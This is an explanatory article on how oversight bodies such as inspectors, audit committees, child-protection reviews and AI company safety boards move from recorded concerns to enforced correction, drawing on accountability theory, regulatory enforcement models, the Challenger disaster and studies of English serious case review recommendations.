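# How oversight bodies turn recognised concerns into binding corrective action

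## What has to happen between noticing a problem and forcing it to be fixed?

An oversight body is a person, committee or agency that examines how others do their work and reports what is wrong with it. Governments run them for hospitals, banks, aviation and child protection. Companies have them for their accounts, and some AI companies now have them for the safety of their systems. These bodies often see a danger early and describe it accurately, but removing it takes several more steps. Most of those steps depend on other people, who often have no duty to take them.

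### The chain, step by step

The first step is detection. In an invented example, a night nurse in a care home for elderly people notices that a bathroom tap runs hot enough to scald. If the nurse only warns the next shift, the tap could go unfixed for years. An inspector later measures the water at 60 degrees Celsius, where the rules allow 44, and records this in a report. The problem is now a *finding*, which means an oversight body has recognised it and put it on record.

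The inspector then asks the manager to correct the problem by fitting a mixing valve in each of the home's twelve bathrooms by June. This request is a *recommendation* if the manager may lawfully decline it, and a *binding order* if the manager has to comply or face a legal or contractual consequence. In *Recommendations but no action* (2024), England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) distinguishes the two by the word "must", which is used for regulatory requirements. A recommendation points out a risk or a possible change and leaves the recipient to decide how to respond.

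In April the manager writes back and agrees, which is *acceptance*, but the water is as hot as before. In May a plumber starts fitting the valves, which is *implementation*. In June someone not employed by the home measures the water temperature, which is *verification*. Nine bathrooms are at 43 degrees, but three are still at 60 because the plumber ran out of valves and the manager never ordered more. The failure now needs a consequence, so the inspector takes the case to the licensing authority, which forbids the home to use the three bathrooms. Moving an unresolved finding to a stronger measure or a higher authority is *escalation*, and a body's formal right to do this is an *escalation power*.

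A resident who burns a hand under a hot tap cannot tell which step failed. The nurse may not have reported the tap, the manager may have refused to install the valves, or the plumber may have set one wrongly. Each failure needs a different remedy. If nobody reported the tap, a heavier fine won't help. A better thermometer won't get the valves installed if the manager is free to refuse them.

### From advice to dismissal

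Oversight bodies differ most in what they can do after they make a finding. The table lists these powers from weakest to strongest, using the same taps as an example.

| Power | What the body does | What the manager can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommends mixing valves | Ignore the letter |
| Require a reply | Obliges the manager to answer in writing | Answer "no", or answer vaguely |
| Publish | Puts the finding and the reply on a public website | Refuse, and put up with the families and the press |
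| Refer | Sends the case to the licensing authority | Wait and see what the authority does |
| Order | Instructs the manager to fit the valves by 1 June | Comply, appeal or break the law |
| Halt | Closes the bathrooms until the valves work | Appeal, with the bathrooms shut meanwhile |
| Fine | Charges the home for each week of delay | Pay, and leave the taps alone |
| Replace the management | Removes the manager and appoints another | Challenge the removal in court |

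The ranking is rough, since publicity sits near the bottom yet can do more damage than a fine. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gives the example of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career fell apart amid negative publicity about allegations of nepotism. A duty to reply can achieve very little. HSSIB's working group met a family whose son had died at 22 months. The coroner, the official who investigates such deaths in England, wrote to six national bodies about the dangers the case had exposed, and all six replied, as the law requires. The family found the replies generic and thought each body was passing the responsibility to another. They then learned that there was no mechanism for challenging a reply, even one that promised no change.

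A body with several powers can escalate from one to another. In 1992 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid, which *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* describes as a ladder of sanctions with coercion as the last resort. The regulator always starts at the base, with persuasion and appeals to social responsibility, and moves up only if these fail. On this model, a polite letter carries more weight from an inspector who could close the building next month than from one who can only write again.

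### Three kinds of body

Three kinds of oversight body come up repeatedly in what follows, and each holds an uneven mixture of these powers.

Child-protection reviews examine cases in which a child has died or suffered serious harm. In England, under the Department for Education's *Working together to safeguard children*, the local authority, the police and the local health board commission a review, publish the improvements it recommends and then audit progress on them. These three partners run many of the services under review, so they are largely checking their own work.

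A company's audit committee is a group of board members who oversee its accounts and outside auditor. For companies listed on American stock exchanges, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Securities and Exchange Commission rule implementing it require the committee's members to be independent. The committee chooses the auditor, must have a procedure for handling complaints about the accounting, and can hire advisers at the company's expense. Management is still responsible for the day-to-day work of fixing a weak accounting system.

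"AI safety board" is a loose name for the groups that AI companies have set up to examine the dangers of their own systems. These include outside advisory councils, committees of the board of directors, and trusts that help choose the directors. Some can only advise, while others can, on paper, delay or stop a model's release.

### What makes an order binding

Statute is the most familiar basis for forcing a correction, though the penalty can be indirect. The SEC's rule, for example, directs the stock exchanges to bar from listing any company that does not meet the audit committee requirements, so a company that ignores them risks losing access to investors.

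A contract can also make a requirement binding. The town council that pays for places in the care home can write the 44-degree limit into its agreement and withhold its fees when the water is too hot. A court order binds because disobeying it is an offence or close to one. A company's charter, which sets out who may decide what, can reserve a decision for a particular committee, so executives who bypass that committee act without authority. But outsiders usually have no right to enforce a charter, and those who do can often vote to change it.

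Many rules fall between an order and a piece of advice. The Department for Education tells readers of its child-protection guidance that they must follow it unless they have a good reason not to, which leaves open who judges the reason. A body can also have binding power at one step and none at the next. Local authorities and health boards in England must review the death of every child who normally lives in their area. Under *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026*, anyone they ask for information must supply it, and they can take legal action against a person who does not. If they then conclude that someone should act, they must tell them, but they have to rely on persuasion to get the correction made.

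### Information, debate and consequences

Bovens's article offers a model of accountability that helps identify what such an arrangement lacks. It treats accountability as a relationship between an *actor*, whose conduct is in question, and a *forum*, to which the actor has to answer. First, the actor must inform the forum about the conduct and justify it. The forum can then ask questions and dispute the answers. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the care home, the manager hands over the temperature records, the inspector asks why three bathrooms are missing from them, and the licence is at stake. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies the model to algorithmic systems, where the information includes technical logs, a company's internal processes and activity on its service.

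Scholars disagree about whether the third part, the possibility of a sanction, belongs in the definition of accountability, since some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens insists on it, though the sanction need not be used. Without that possibility, the actor is merely volunteering information. A body that has never fined anyone may therefore still be holding people to account, so the number of fines it has issued is a poor measure of its strength.

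An advisory body lacks the third part, consequences, or at least cannot impose any itself. Bovens wrote "consequences" where others wrote "sanctions" so as not to exclude ombudsmen, who investigate citizens' complaints against public bodies. In many countries ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but they can still be very effective in getting redress because they report to parliament, which presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency. Bovens calls this *diagonal accountability*, and it works only if someone above the agency reads the reports and cares about the findings. In *Accountability in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Schillemans (2008) examines Dutch agencies that answer to clients, stakeholders and peers who have no authority over them. He argues that these arrangements stimulate learning but cannot replace a superior.

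Some advisory bodies cannot question the response to their recommendations. A British public inquiry, for example, ceases to exist when it delivers its report. In *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024), the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee pointed out that the government has no obligation to act on an inquiry's report or to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation, and that nobody systematically monitors the recommendations it accepts. The committee wanted a new parliamentary committee to take over the questioning.

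Bovens's three parts do not ensure that the tap is repaired, because a home can pay its fine and leave the water as it is. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the introduction to a later book on the subject, keeps the three parts and adds that the forum may have the actor's decision corrected, or the actor may see the need for correction unprompted. It also describes forums with large formal powers, including parliaments, that prove to be "paper tigers" when they are unwilling or unable to monitor. Such forums have *formal authority*, the right to decide under law, contract or charter, but little *real authority*, which is effective control over the decision and depends on information, time and independence. An inspector who has the right to close a building but only one afternoon a year to visit it also has little real authority.

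### Why success rates mislead

An oversight body can measure its success by how many of its recommendations are accepted, implemented, independently verified or shown to work. Suppose a body makes 100 recommendations. Recipients accept 80 and report that they have carried out 60. Outside checkers confirm that 40 were carried out, and there is evidence that 25 reduced harm. The body could truthfully report a success rate of 80% or 25%, depending on which measure it chose.

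Changing the denominator changes the success rate. The 25 effective changes are about 63% of the 40 that checkers confirmed, which sounds respectable. The gap between 60 and 40 is also ambiguous. Checkers may have visited all 60 and found 20 false reports, or they may have visited only 40 before running out of money. A high acceptance rate may mean only that the body asks for things its recipients were going to do anyway.

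Acceptance and implementation rates can differ widely. In 2014 the House of Lords made 33 recommendations about the Inquiries Act 2005, the law under which ministers set up public inquiries. The House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee later recalled in a letter to the Cabinet Office that the government had accepted 19 of them (58%) in whole or in part. Ten years on, the government had implemented none of them, according to Global Insight's *UK parliament report stresses need to implement public inquiry recommendations*.

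For most recommendations in English healthcare, there are no figures on what happened after the recipient replied, if replies are counted at all. HSSIB found that few recommendations require a formal response, that most of the bodies issuing them never follow up, and that these bodies seldom know how their recommendations affected patients.

It is also not obvious that hospitals should carry out every recommendation they receive. One NHS register for maternity and newborn care alone holds 708 recommendations from national reports and audits, and hospitals told HSSIB's group that some of the recommendations they receive duplicate or contradict one another. *Why safety recommendations don't (always) work* (Macrae, 2025) calls this the abundance problem and describes a second problem, that some recommendations rest on weak evidence. A hospital that carries out only half of the recommendations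 it receives may be negligent or may be choosing sensibly, and we can't tell which from the percentage.

### The trouble with studying only disasters

Much of the evidence on ignored warnings comes from inquiries into deaths, collapses and scandals. England's national child-protection panel, for instance, considers national reviews only of serious incidents that local authorities have reported to it. Such reviews can show in detail how the process from warning to correction failed in a given case, but not how often it fails.

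In a hypothetical region, agencies record 1,000 concerns in a year, deal properly with 950 and neglect 50. Ten of the neglected concerns end in a death. An inquiry into those deaths finds a neglected warning in every case, although the agencies neglected only 5% of all concerns. If they had neglected 500 but only the same ten had ended in a death, the inquiry would have read the same ten files and reached the same conclusion.

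The same difficulty affects claims about what would have happened otherwise. Global Insight reports that the Lords committee heard expert testimony that carrying out the recommendations of an earlier hospital inquiry could have made later patient deaths at Mid Staffordshire less likely. This may well be right, but measuring how much difference the recommendations made would also require data on hospitals that ignored them and had no scandal, and on hospitals that followed them and had one anyway. Inquiries examine neither group. The reviews of all child deaths cover more cases, since they include every death whatever its cause, but they too leave out children whom a timely visit kept alive. An estimate of how often concerns lead to corrections has to start when someone records a concern and follow every case from there, including the many in which nothing further happens.

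## Why would a body that sees a problem fail to act on it?

Economists and sociologists have offered several explanations for why oversight bodies fail to act on recorded concerns. They disagree about whether the people who did nothing knew they were leaving a danger in place. In some theories, reviewers saw the danger but judged that speaking up would achieve too little. In others, overseers could not tell whether there was a danger, or had stopped thinking of it as one.

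### The reviewer's choice

Suppose a reviewer has found what may be a danger and must decide whether to escalate. On a simple cost-benefit view, the reviewer escalates if

p × q × H > K

p is the chance that the problem is real, q is the chance that escalation leads to a fix, and H is the harm the fix would prevent. K is the downside for the reviewer, which may include lost time, a soured relationship with management or a damaged career.

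Suppose H is 100, p is 0.3 and K is 20. If q is 0.5, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, which is less than 20, so the reviewer stays silent. If q is 0.9, the benefit is 27 and the reviewer acts, although the danger is the same. The reviewer acts only when q is above about 0.67, so one whose earlier letters went unanswered may keep quiet about something that a better-connected colleague would report. If every reviewer reasons this way, nobody finds out whether q was as low as they feared.

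The inequality also assumes, generously, that the reviewer gives H full weight. The harm usually falls on other people, such as patients or depositors, while the reviewer bears K personally. A reviewer who gives other people's harm half the weight of K would stay silent even at a q of 0.9, because halving the weight of H reduces 27 to 13.5.

### The recipient's choice

The value of q depends largely on whoever receives the finding. The simplest assumption is that the recipient complies if the fix costs less than the expected penalty for refusing. If the fix costs 5 and refusing carries a 20% chance of a penalty of 20, the expected penalty is 4, so the recipient refuses. If the overseer also publishes every refusal, and the recipient is certain to lose 2 in reputation as a result, the expected loss from refusing rises to 6 and the recipient complies. To get the same result without publication,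 the overseer would have to raise the chance of the penalty above 25%.

A company can lose its reputation without losing money. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on interviews with executives of large corporations that had been through publicity crises over alleged wrongdoing. Serious financial damage was not widespread, but the executives cared deeply about their own and their company's good name.

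Recipients can also stall. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which a firm that would eventually comply still gains by waiting, because it postpones the expense and may win concessions. The firm loses this incentive only if the penalty grows in the meantime.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reviewed research on real organisations in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) and found little support for this picture. In one set of 17 case studies of misconduct by public bodies, only two showed managers carefully weighing costs and benefits. Others broke rules because they were incompetent or had misunderstood the law. The model can also fail to predict compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite report that profit-making nursing homes often agree to expensive changes in places where inspectors never prosecute anyone. Many recipients care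 about more than costs, so the inequality is best treated as a benchmark for those that don't.

### A veto without information

Some overseers have the power to reject proposals but rarely use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this with a model of a principal, such as a board of directors, and an agent, such as the company's management. The principal has formal authority and can overrule the agent at will. Neither knows at the start which projects are good, and each decides how much effort to put into finding out.

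The principal becomes informed with probability E and then picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If she learns nothing but the agent has become informed, which happens with probability e, she approves his proposal. This is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far his favourite project serves her interests. Her expected payoff is therefore

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of finding out

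Suppose a board has a 10% chance of knowing enough to decide for itself (E = 0.1) and management has an 80% chance (e = 0.8). The board then decides on its own knowledge in 10% of cases and approves what management proposes in another 72% (0.9 × 0.8). In the remaining 18%, neither side knows enough to act. The board holds a full veto throughout, but it approves so much because its own uninformed choice would probably turn out worse. Real authority has therefore passed to management without any change in the rules.

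Overseers investigate less when they are overworked or pressed for time. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them usually have to approve it. When several overseers share the benefits of checking, each may leave the work to the others. An overseer also investigates less when she trusts the agent she oversees or knows he is diligent, which is sensible on average but leaves her exposed when the trust is misplaced.

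A veto can even reduce what the overseer learns. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from his superior's tells her less when she can overrule him, because she would use the information to do so. People could therefore stop confiding in an advisory committee once it gains a veto.

These results assume that the agent's favourite project is, on average, better for the principal than doing nothing, which is why she approves it blindly. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the possible projects would harm her, and the agent can prove which one it is, she can withhold approval until he rules it out. A veto is therefore useful even to an ignorant overseer, if she insists on seeing the evidence first. The model also concerns decisions where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Where both sides know what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more checking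 produces better behaviour. A scalding tap is a problem of this second kind, but the safety of an untested product is much less so.

### Advice from someone with different interests

Overseers can ask for information they lack, and reviewers with little power can pass what they know to someone with more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much information an adviser can convey this way when the adviser and the decision-maker want different things and the decision-maker can't check the adviser's claims.

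Suppose the severity of a danger can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A safety reviewer knows the severity, but a manager does not. The manager wants a response that matches the severity, while the reviewer always wants one 0.1 stronger. If the manager believed the reviewer's figures, the reviewer would report 0.6 for a danger of 0.5. The manager would learn to subtract the excess, the reviewer would add more to compensate, and the figures would become useless.

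The reviewer can still send a cruder message, calling any severity below 0.3 "minor" and any above it "serious". The manager responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a severity of exactly 0.3, the reviewer wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so has no preference between the words. Below that point the reviewer prefers the response to "minor", and above it the response to "serious", so there is no reason to lie. But the manager can't tell a danger of 0.35 from one of 0.95. If the reviewer wanted a response 0.25 higher than the manager did, instead of 0.1 higher, no message would carry any information.

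Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser in their model always reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, they also showed that advice becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences become more alike. A body known for always wanting more caution will therefore struggle to convey that this time the danger is extreme. Management's reports to its overseers are limited in the same way, except that management is biased towards less caution.

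An overseer can avoid this problem by relying on evidence it can verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of model with another in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they disclose. A temperature log fits the second kind better. A right to inspect records is therefore worth more to an overseer than a right to receive assurances, especially when management disagrees with the overseer.

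### The threat behind the polite letter

The enforcement pyramid is a theory of how an overseer can secure compliance without using its strongest powers. In one of Ayres and Braithwaite's examples, the regulator starts with persuasion and can escalate to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the permanent loss of the firm's licence. The layers narrow towards the top because the regulator uses the harsher measures less often. It follows tit-for-tat, a strategy Ayres and Braithwaite take from game theory. The regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies.

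The middle layers matter because a very severe penalty may be too drastic to use. A broadcasting regulator that can only take a television station off the air is unlikely to do so over a minor breach, and the station knows this. In the recipient's inequality, a penalty of 1,000 with a 0.1% chance of use has an expected value of 1, while a penalty of 20 with a 20% chance has an expected value of 4.

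Ayres and Braithwaite also suggest that the more severe a regulator's last resort, the more it can settle by persuasion. They quote Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls in the Second World War and had the impression that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. He thought the other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was credible.

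The evidence for this part of the theory is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies identified a group that hardly ever used their enormous powers, including a central bank that could take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns", but acknowledge that the data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals. Some regulators manage on reputation alone. Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors who could expect only trivial fines from the courts, so they presented prosecution as inevitable and stressed the humiliation of appearing in court. A firm willing to fight the case could have exposed the bluff.

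Ayres and Braithwaite admit some limits themselves. A firm that will never meet the regulator again has little reason to cooperate, and fines have no effect on an owner who would rather lose the business than obey. Vaughan's review also mentions several studies in which a deterrent approach reduced compliance, though this partly supports starting gently, as the pyramid does.

A more practical objection is that a ladder of sanctions is of little use to a regulator whose inspectors are in the wrong place. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) describe a government department that deployed its staff too inflexibly to adjust its inspections, and ask what existing theories offer regulators with such problems. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* criticises the "big gun", the severe sanction held in reserve. It cites research in which nonviolent resistance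 to regimes was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and a violent wing made nonviolent movements less effective. The article treats this as a refutation of the idea as a general theory of social action, but uprisings are very different from nursing-home licensing, and the finding is weak evidence about whether fines work.

Regulators with few powers of their own may still be able to apply more pressure by enlisting other organisations. Braithwaite presents this approach in a later "pyramid of networked escalation" on his web page *responsive regulation*.

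### Oversight for the sake of appearance

The theories so far assume that somebody wants the oversight to work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, describe organisations in which nobody wants to look too closely. They argue that schools, hospitals and companies adopt many of their departments and procedures because outsiders see them as signs of a properly run organisation. A company may commission economic forecasts that no one reads, because the forecasts reassure investors and give managers an excuse if the plan fails. A "No Smoking" sign helps protect an organisation against a charge of negligence even if no one enforces it.

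Inspection threatens this arrangement because it can put failures on the public record. Organisations therefore keep their formal structure separate from the daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. They leave goals vague, avoid collecting data on results and turn inspection into a ceremony. Outsiders often go along with it, and accrediting agencies and boards of trustees take credentials at face value. An oversight committee in such an organisation could do everything its founders wanted by meeting every quarter and publishing a report, without changing anything.

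Meyer and Rowan do not regard decoupling as fraud. People who assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith often sort out problems informally, and this may be the best way to get work done when the rules don't fit it. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. Their article offers propositions and illustrations but no measurements, so it is tempting to apply the theory in hindsight to any committee that achieved little. A fair test would need evidence of decoupling that predates the failure, such as managers spending more and more time on the organisation's image and less on coordinating its work.

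### How warnings come to seem normal

Vaughan's best-known research concerns people who cared about safety, looked hard at a danger and became used to it. In January 1986 NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven shortly after launch because one of the solid rocket boosters failed. The boosters' rubber seals, called O-rings, had eroded on earlier flights. Vaughan drew on an archive of more than 200,000 documents and concluded that NASA's managers had followed the agency's rules and that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct. The accepted explanation had been that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule overruled their engineers and knowingly broke safety rules.

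When a shuttle booster came back damaged, engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk. They then analysed it, judged it acceptable and used that judgement as the baseline for the next flight. Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. In *System Effects*, she explains why the warnings seemed less alarming at the time than they did afterwards. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the engineers had solved the problem. Some damage occurred in such unusual conditions that nobody expected it to recur. Other damage became so common that it seemed to show the shuttle was performing as predicted.

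NASA had also flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle, which was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a flaw destroyed the shuttle on an average of one flight in 25, there would still be a 38% chance of 24 safe returns in a row (0.96^24).

In the reviewer's inequality, p had gradually fallen until there seemed to be little to escalate. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued against launching in the cold. But they were arguing against years of official decisions, some of them their own, that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

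Everyone at NASA knew about the problem with the seals, but the overseers could not see how serious it was. Every launch went through a formal, adversarial review with four levels, but the upper levels relied on the project engineers' analysis. NASA's own safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run independent tests, while an outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, because the organisation's structure obscured the danger without anyone hiding it. The overseers resemble Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, except that here the agent had misjudged the danger too.

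After NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a new safety office with direct authority over all of the agency's safety bodies. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck it during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and engineers had come to accept it, as they had accepted O-ring damage before Challenger.

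Vaughan chose NASA because it had failed, so the case can't show how often accepted anomalies end in disaster. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) partly addresses this problem by comparing NASA with American air traffic control, which also works to tight schedules and has long been short of money but has mostly kept aircraft safe. Money shortages and deadlines are evidently not enough to cause a catastrophe. However, the comparison can't isolate what made the difference, partly because aircraft are standardised and the shuttle was experimental.

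### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories come apart when a body's powers change. Suppose a committee that could only advise gains the right to halt a project.

| Theory | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's inequality | The committee escalates more often, because q has risen | Reviewers who expect to succeed stay as quiet as those who don't |
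| Aghion and Tirole | It approves nearly everything unless it also gains time and information | A poorly informed committee often overrules management, and is right |
| Crawford and Sobel | Management's uncheckable reports stay vague where interests differ | Such reports turn out to be precise and accurate |
| Ayres and Braithwaite | It rarely halts anything, and management fixes more problems after a polite request | Management fixes no more problems than before |
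| Meyer and Rowan | The new power features in the company's publicity while the work stays the same | Management hands over data on results and changes the work |
| Vaughan | The committee lets familiar anomalies pass | Each recurrence makes it more worried |

Counting halts, like counting fines, settles little, because most of these theories allow for a power that the committee never uses. Checking whether anyone fixed the problems is more useful. Counting how often an overseer overrules management has a similar weakness. As Aghion and Tirole point out, subordinates may not propose what they expect their superior to reject, so an effective overseer can have few refusals on record. Earlier drafts of a proposal may therefore show more of the overseer's influence than the final vote does.

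The most useful evidence is what reviewers wrote before they knew the outcome. This applies to both the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, and OpenAI's safety committee, which can delay a release. If reviewers recorded a serious concern but took it no further, the likely explanations are a low q, a high K or a lack of power. If they recorded that the problem was within normal limits, Vaughan's theory fits better, and more power would probably not have helped.

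## What happens to the recommendations of child death and abuse reviews?

Since 1988, local services in England have reviewed their own part in cases where a child dies or suffers serious harm through abuse or neglect, and recommended changes. Their reports contain findings, recommendations and usually deadlines. Researchers working for the government tried to track whether each recommendation was carried out, but they could obtain only about a quarter of the reports they expected.

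### From the review to the action plan

The government called these reviews *serious case reviews* until 2018–19, when *local child safeguarding practice reviews* replaced them. A local committee of social services, police, health and other agencies ran each serious case review. Under guidance issued in 2006, every agency that had dealt with the family wrote an account of its own conduct, and an outside author combined the accounts into one report with recommendations. The purpose was to learn how the agencies could work together better. Coroners and criminal courts dealt with how the child had died and who was to blame.

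The agencies under review were also the ones that had to make the corrections. Under national guidance, each was to adopt an action plan at senior level, setting out who would do what, by when, and how the results would be judged. From 2006, the senior officer who commissioned an agency's report on its own actions was also responsible for acting on the report's recommendations. Agencies had therefore often helped to write the recommendations they received. This made them likely to accept the recommendations, but it was less certain that they would carry them out or that anyone would check.

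In the present system, the local authority, the police and the local health board first carry out a rapid review, and may then commission a full review. A national body, the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel, receives about 40 rapid and full reviews a month, according to the UK Government's *Establishing a Child Protection Authority in England* (2026). The Panel can also commission its own reviews and make national recommendations, but it can't order anyone to carry out those recommendations.

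### Looking for the results

The government commissioned a study of the reviews from 2001–03, partly to find out whether agencies had carried out their action plans on time. In *Improving safeguarding practice*, Rose and Barnes (2008) explain that they had planned to draw a representative sample from a new national database, but its records were incomplete and could not be used to trace a case from the first notification to the last completed action. They then asked the regional inspection offices for every report from the two years. The Department of Health expected at least 180. After several months 45 had arrived, some without action plans, and 40 were complete enough to study.

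Rose and Barnes also had trouble getting interviews. They wanted to speak to staff involved in 20 of the cases, but many of the committee chairs had moved on, and the researchers managed only ten telephone interviews. They dropped the planned interviews with inspectors because the inspectorate was being merged into a new body.

The study therefore gives no implementation rate. Rose and Barnes found "limited evidence of local implementation", which does not establish that the agencies did little. Nobody knew why these 40 reports had surfaced and the others had not. If well-organised areas were more likely to send in their files, the sample makes the system look better than it was. The failed search also shows that central government had no reliable way of checking whether agencies had done what they promised.

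The plans that did arrive were often hard to check. Of the 40 reviews, 24 had plans with completion dates and 21 named a lead officer for each action. Only 12 fully explained how the agencies would check whether the actions had worked. None gave the cost of the work, even where it meant hiring staff. One plan contained more than a hundred action points, and Rose and Barnes thought it very unlikely that the agencies would complete them all.

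Some of the managers they interviewed were confident that their agencies had made the changes. Others said that committees tended to sign off a plan once the agencies had met enough of its recommendations, or that the next review absorbed whatever was unfinished. One manager reported that every action had been signed off but could not say for certain that practice had changed. These managers had reason to present their own work favourably, so their doubts deserve some weight. A lead officer in another case admitted that the recommendations had been bland and had matched work already under way.

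When asked what had helped, the managers mentioned the shock of the death, a confident local committee, regular audits, and recommendations that agreed with national policy. A review seems to have been most useful to people who already wanted a change and needed an argument for it. Lack of money and staff turnover got in the way, and the slow pace of the reviews probably did too. Of the 33 dated reports, 15 were completed more than a year after the incident, by which time some of the staff who needed the lesson would have left. The 2006 guidance set a limit of about five months, unless the inspectorate agreed to a longer one.

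### Forty-seven recommendations at a time

Officials and auditors responded to vague plans by asking for "SMART" recommendations (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and timely). In *A study of recommendations arising from serious case reviews 2009-2010*, Brandon, Sidebotham and colleagues studied the effects of this. They read the recommendations from 33 reviews, counted the recommendations in the 20 reviews for which they had a full set, and examined the five available action plans.

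The 20 reviews contained 932 recommendations, although national guidance was to make few. Each review had between 10 and 94, with an average of 47. Rose and Barnes had found 20 or fewer in 25 of their 40 reports, but they counted only those in the main report. The later figure includes the recommendations that each agency made to itself, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the increase is real.

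Brandon and colleagues show how the demand for precision can lengthen a list. To make a complicated recommendation specific, a board divides it into several tasks, each with its own deadline and evidence of completion. This format best suits concrete tasks, such as changing the wording of a protocol, updating a leaflet or counting the family doctors who attend a course. Attendance figures don't show whether those doctors now recognise an abused child. One plan defined success as staff being able to recall the lessons and how their practice would change, but didn't specify how anyone would measure this.

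Reviewers tended not to make recommendations about the harder problems they found. They often described *disguised compliance*, in which parents appear to cooperate to keep professionals at a distance, but rarely made a recommendation about it. The same was true of poverty and bad housing, and of professionals who failed to challenge parents or each other. An interviewee in an earlier study by Sinclair and Bullock had noticed that the problem of parents who are hostile and lie was turned into "awareness training" because training could be measured and ticked off.

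Some of these omissions were sensible. At least seven of the 20 cases involved young parents, but a rule that treated every teenage mother as a danger to her child would produce many false alarms. Brandon and colleagues thought such cases called for judgement, which depends on good supervision and enough staff for workers to get to know a family. They acknowledged that a fully staffed and well supported workforce is not simple to recommend or achieve.

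The five action plans were better than those Rose and Barnes had seen. Each made someone responsible for every action and allowed no more than a year. But the recommendations that were easy to implement rarely dealt with complex judgement. If a review makes 40 recommendations about training and procedures and seven about supervision and staffing, a board can complete only the first group and still report an implementation rate of 85%.

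The study relied on documents and covered only five plans. It did not follow children or measure which changes made them safer. Experienced researchers reasonably judge that the easy recommendations matter less, and earlier studies suggest the same, but none of this work tested that claim.

### A new procedure after every death

Eileen Munro, a social work professor who reviewed English child protection for the government in 2010–11, criticised recommendations of this kind for putting compliance ahead of professional judgement. When reviewers find that a social worker missed something, they recommend a procedure to prevent it from happening again. These procedures accumulate because nobody is responsible for removing them. Social workers then spend more time following instructions and have less for families, which makes further mistakes more likely.

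The counts fit the first half of this argument. In the reviews from 2001–03, Rose and Barnes classified 104 recommendations as concerning existing procedures and 94 as calling for new ones, compared with 20 about supervision and seven about new staff. Yet some of the people they interviewed thought the procedures were already adequate but staff did not follow them, in which case adding another procedure would be unlikely to help. Some interviewees had handled as many as three reviews a year. At the later average of 47 recommendations per review, that would be 141 recommendations a year and 705 in five years. The second half of the argument, that the accumulation causes new mistakes, is plausible, but counting recommendations can't establish it.

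Munro wanted reviewers to adopt a *systems approach*, which the health service had borrowed from engineering. Investigators who use it treat a human error as the start of the inquiry and ask why the error made sense to the person at the time. Suppose a social worker did not visit a child for six weeks. A conventional review might recommend reminding staff of the rules on visits. A systems review might find that the worker had taken over a sick colleague's cases and that the manager could not see which visits were overdue. The recommendation would then go to the manager, or to whoever sets the budget.

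There is still a case for recommending procedures, because a recommendation that leaves plenty of room for judgement also makes it easy to do nothing, and a body without powers can hold the recipient to little except the wording. Handley and Green, who devised an audit method for these reviews, advised using hard-to-audit recommendations sparingly, even though they thought such recommendations could make the most difference to children. Brandon and colleagues proposed keeping the SMART format where a recommendation is necessary, but allowing local boards to make some recommendations that are difficult to measure and to rely less on recommendations altogether.

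### Do repeated findings prove a failure to learn?

In 2003 the health secretary presented to Parliament the report on Victoria Climbié, an eight-year-old murdered in London by her great-aunt and the great-aunt's partner. He told MPs that there had been dozens of such inquiries over the past few decades, with remarkable consistency in both what had gone wrong and the proposed remedies. When reviewers keep finding that agencies failed to share information, many people conclude that the agencies must not have acted on the earlier reviews.

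*Learning from serious case reviews*, by Sidebotham, Brandon and colleagues, lists six things that might contribute to the repetition. Some support the accusation, such as a failure to follow up recommendations or to turn findings into specific goals. Others are faults in the reviews themselves, which may be badly focused or avoid serious issues for fear of apportioning blame. The list comes from the background to the study, which did not measure how much each factor contributes.

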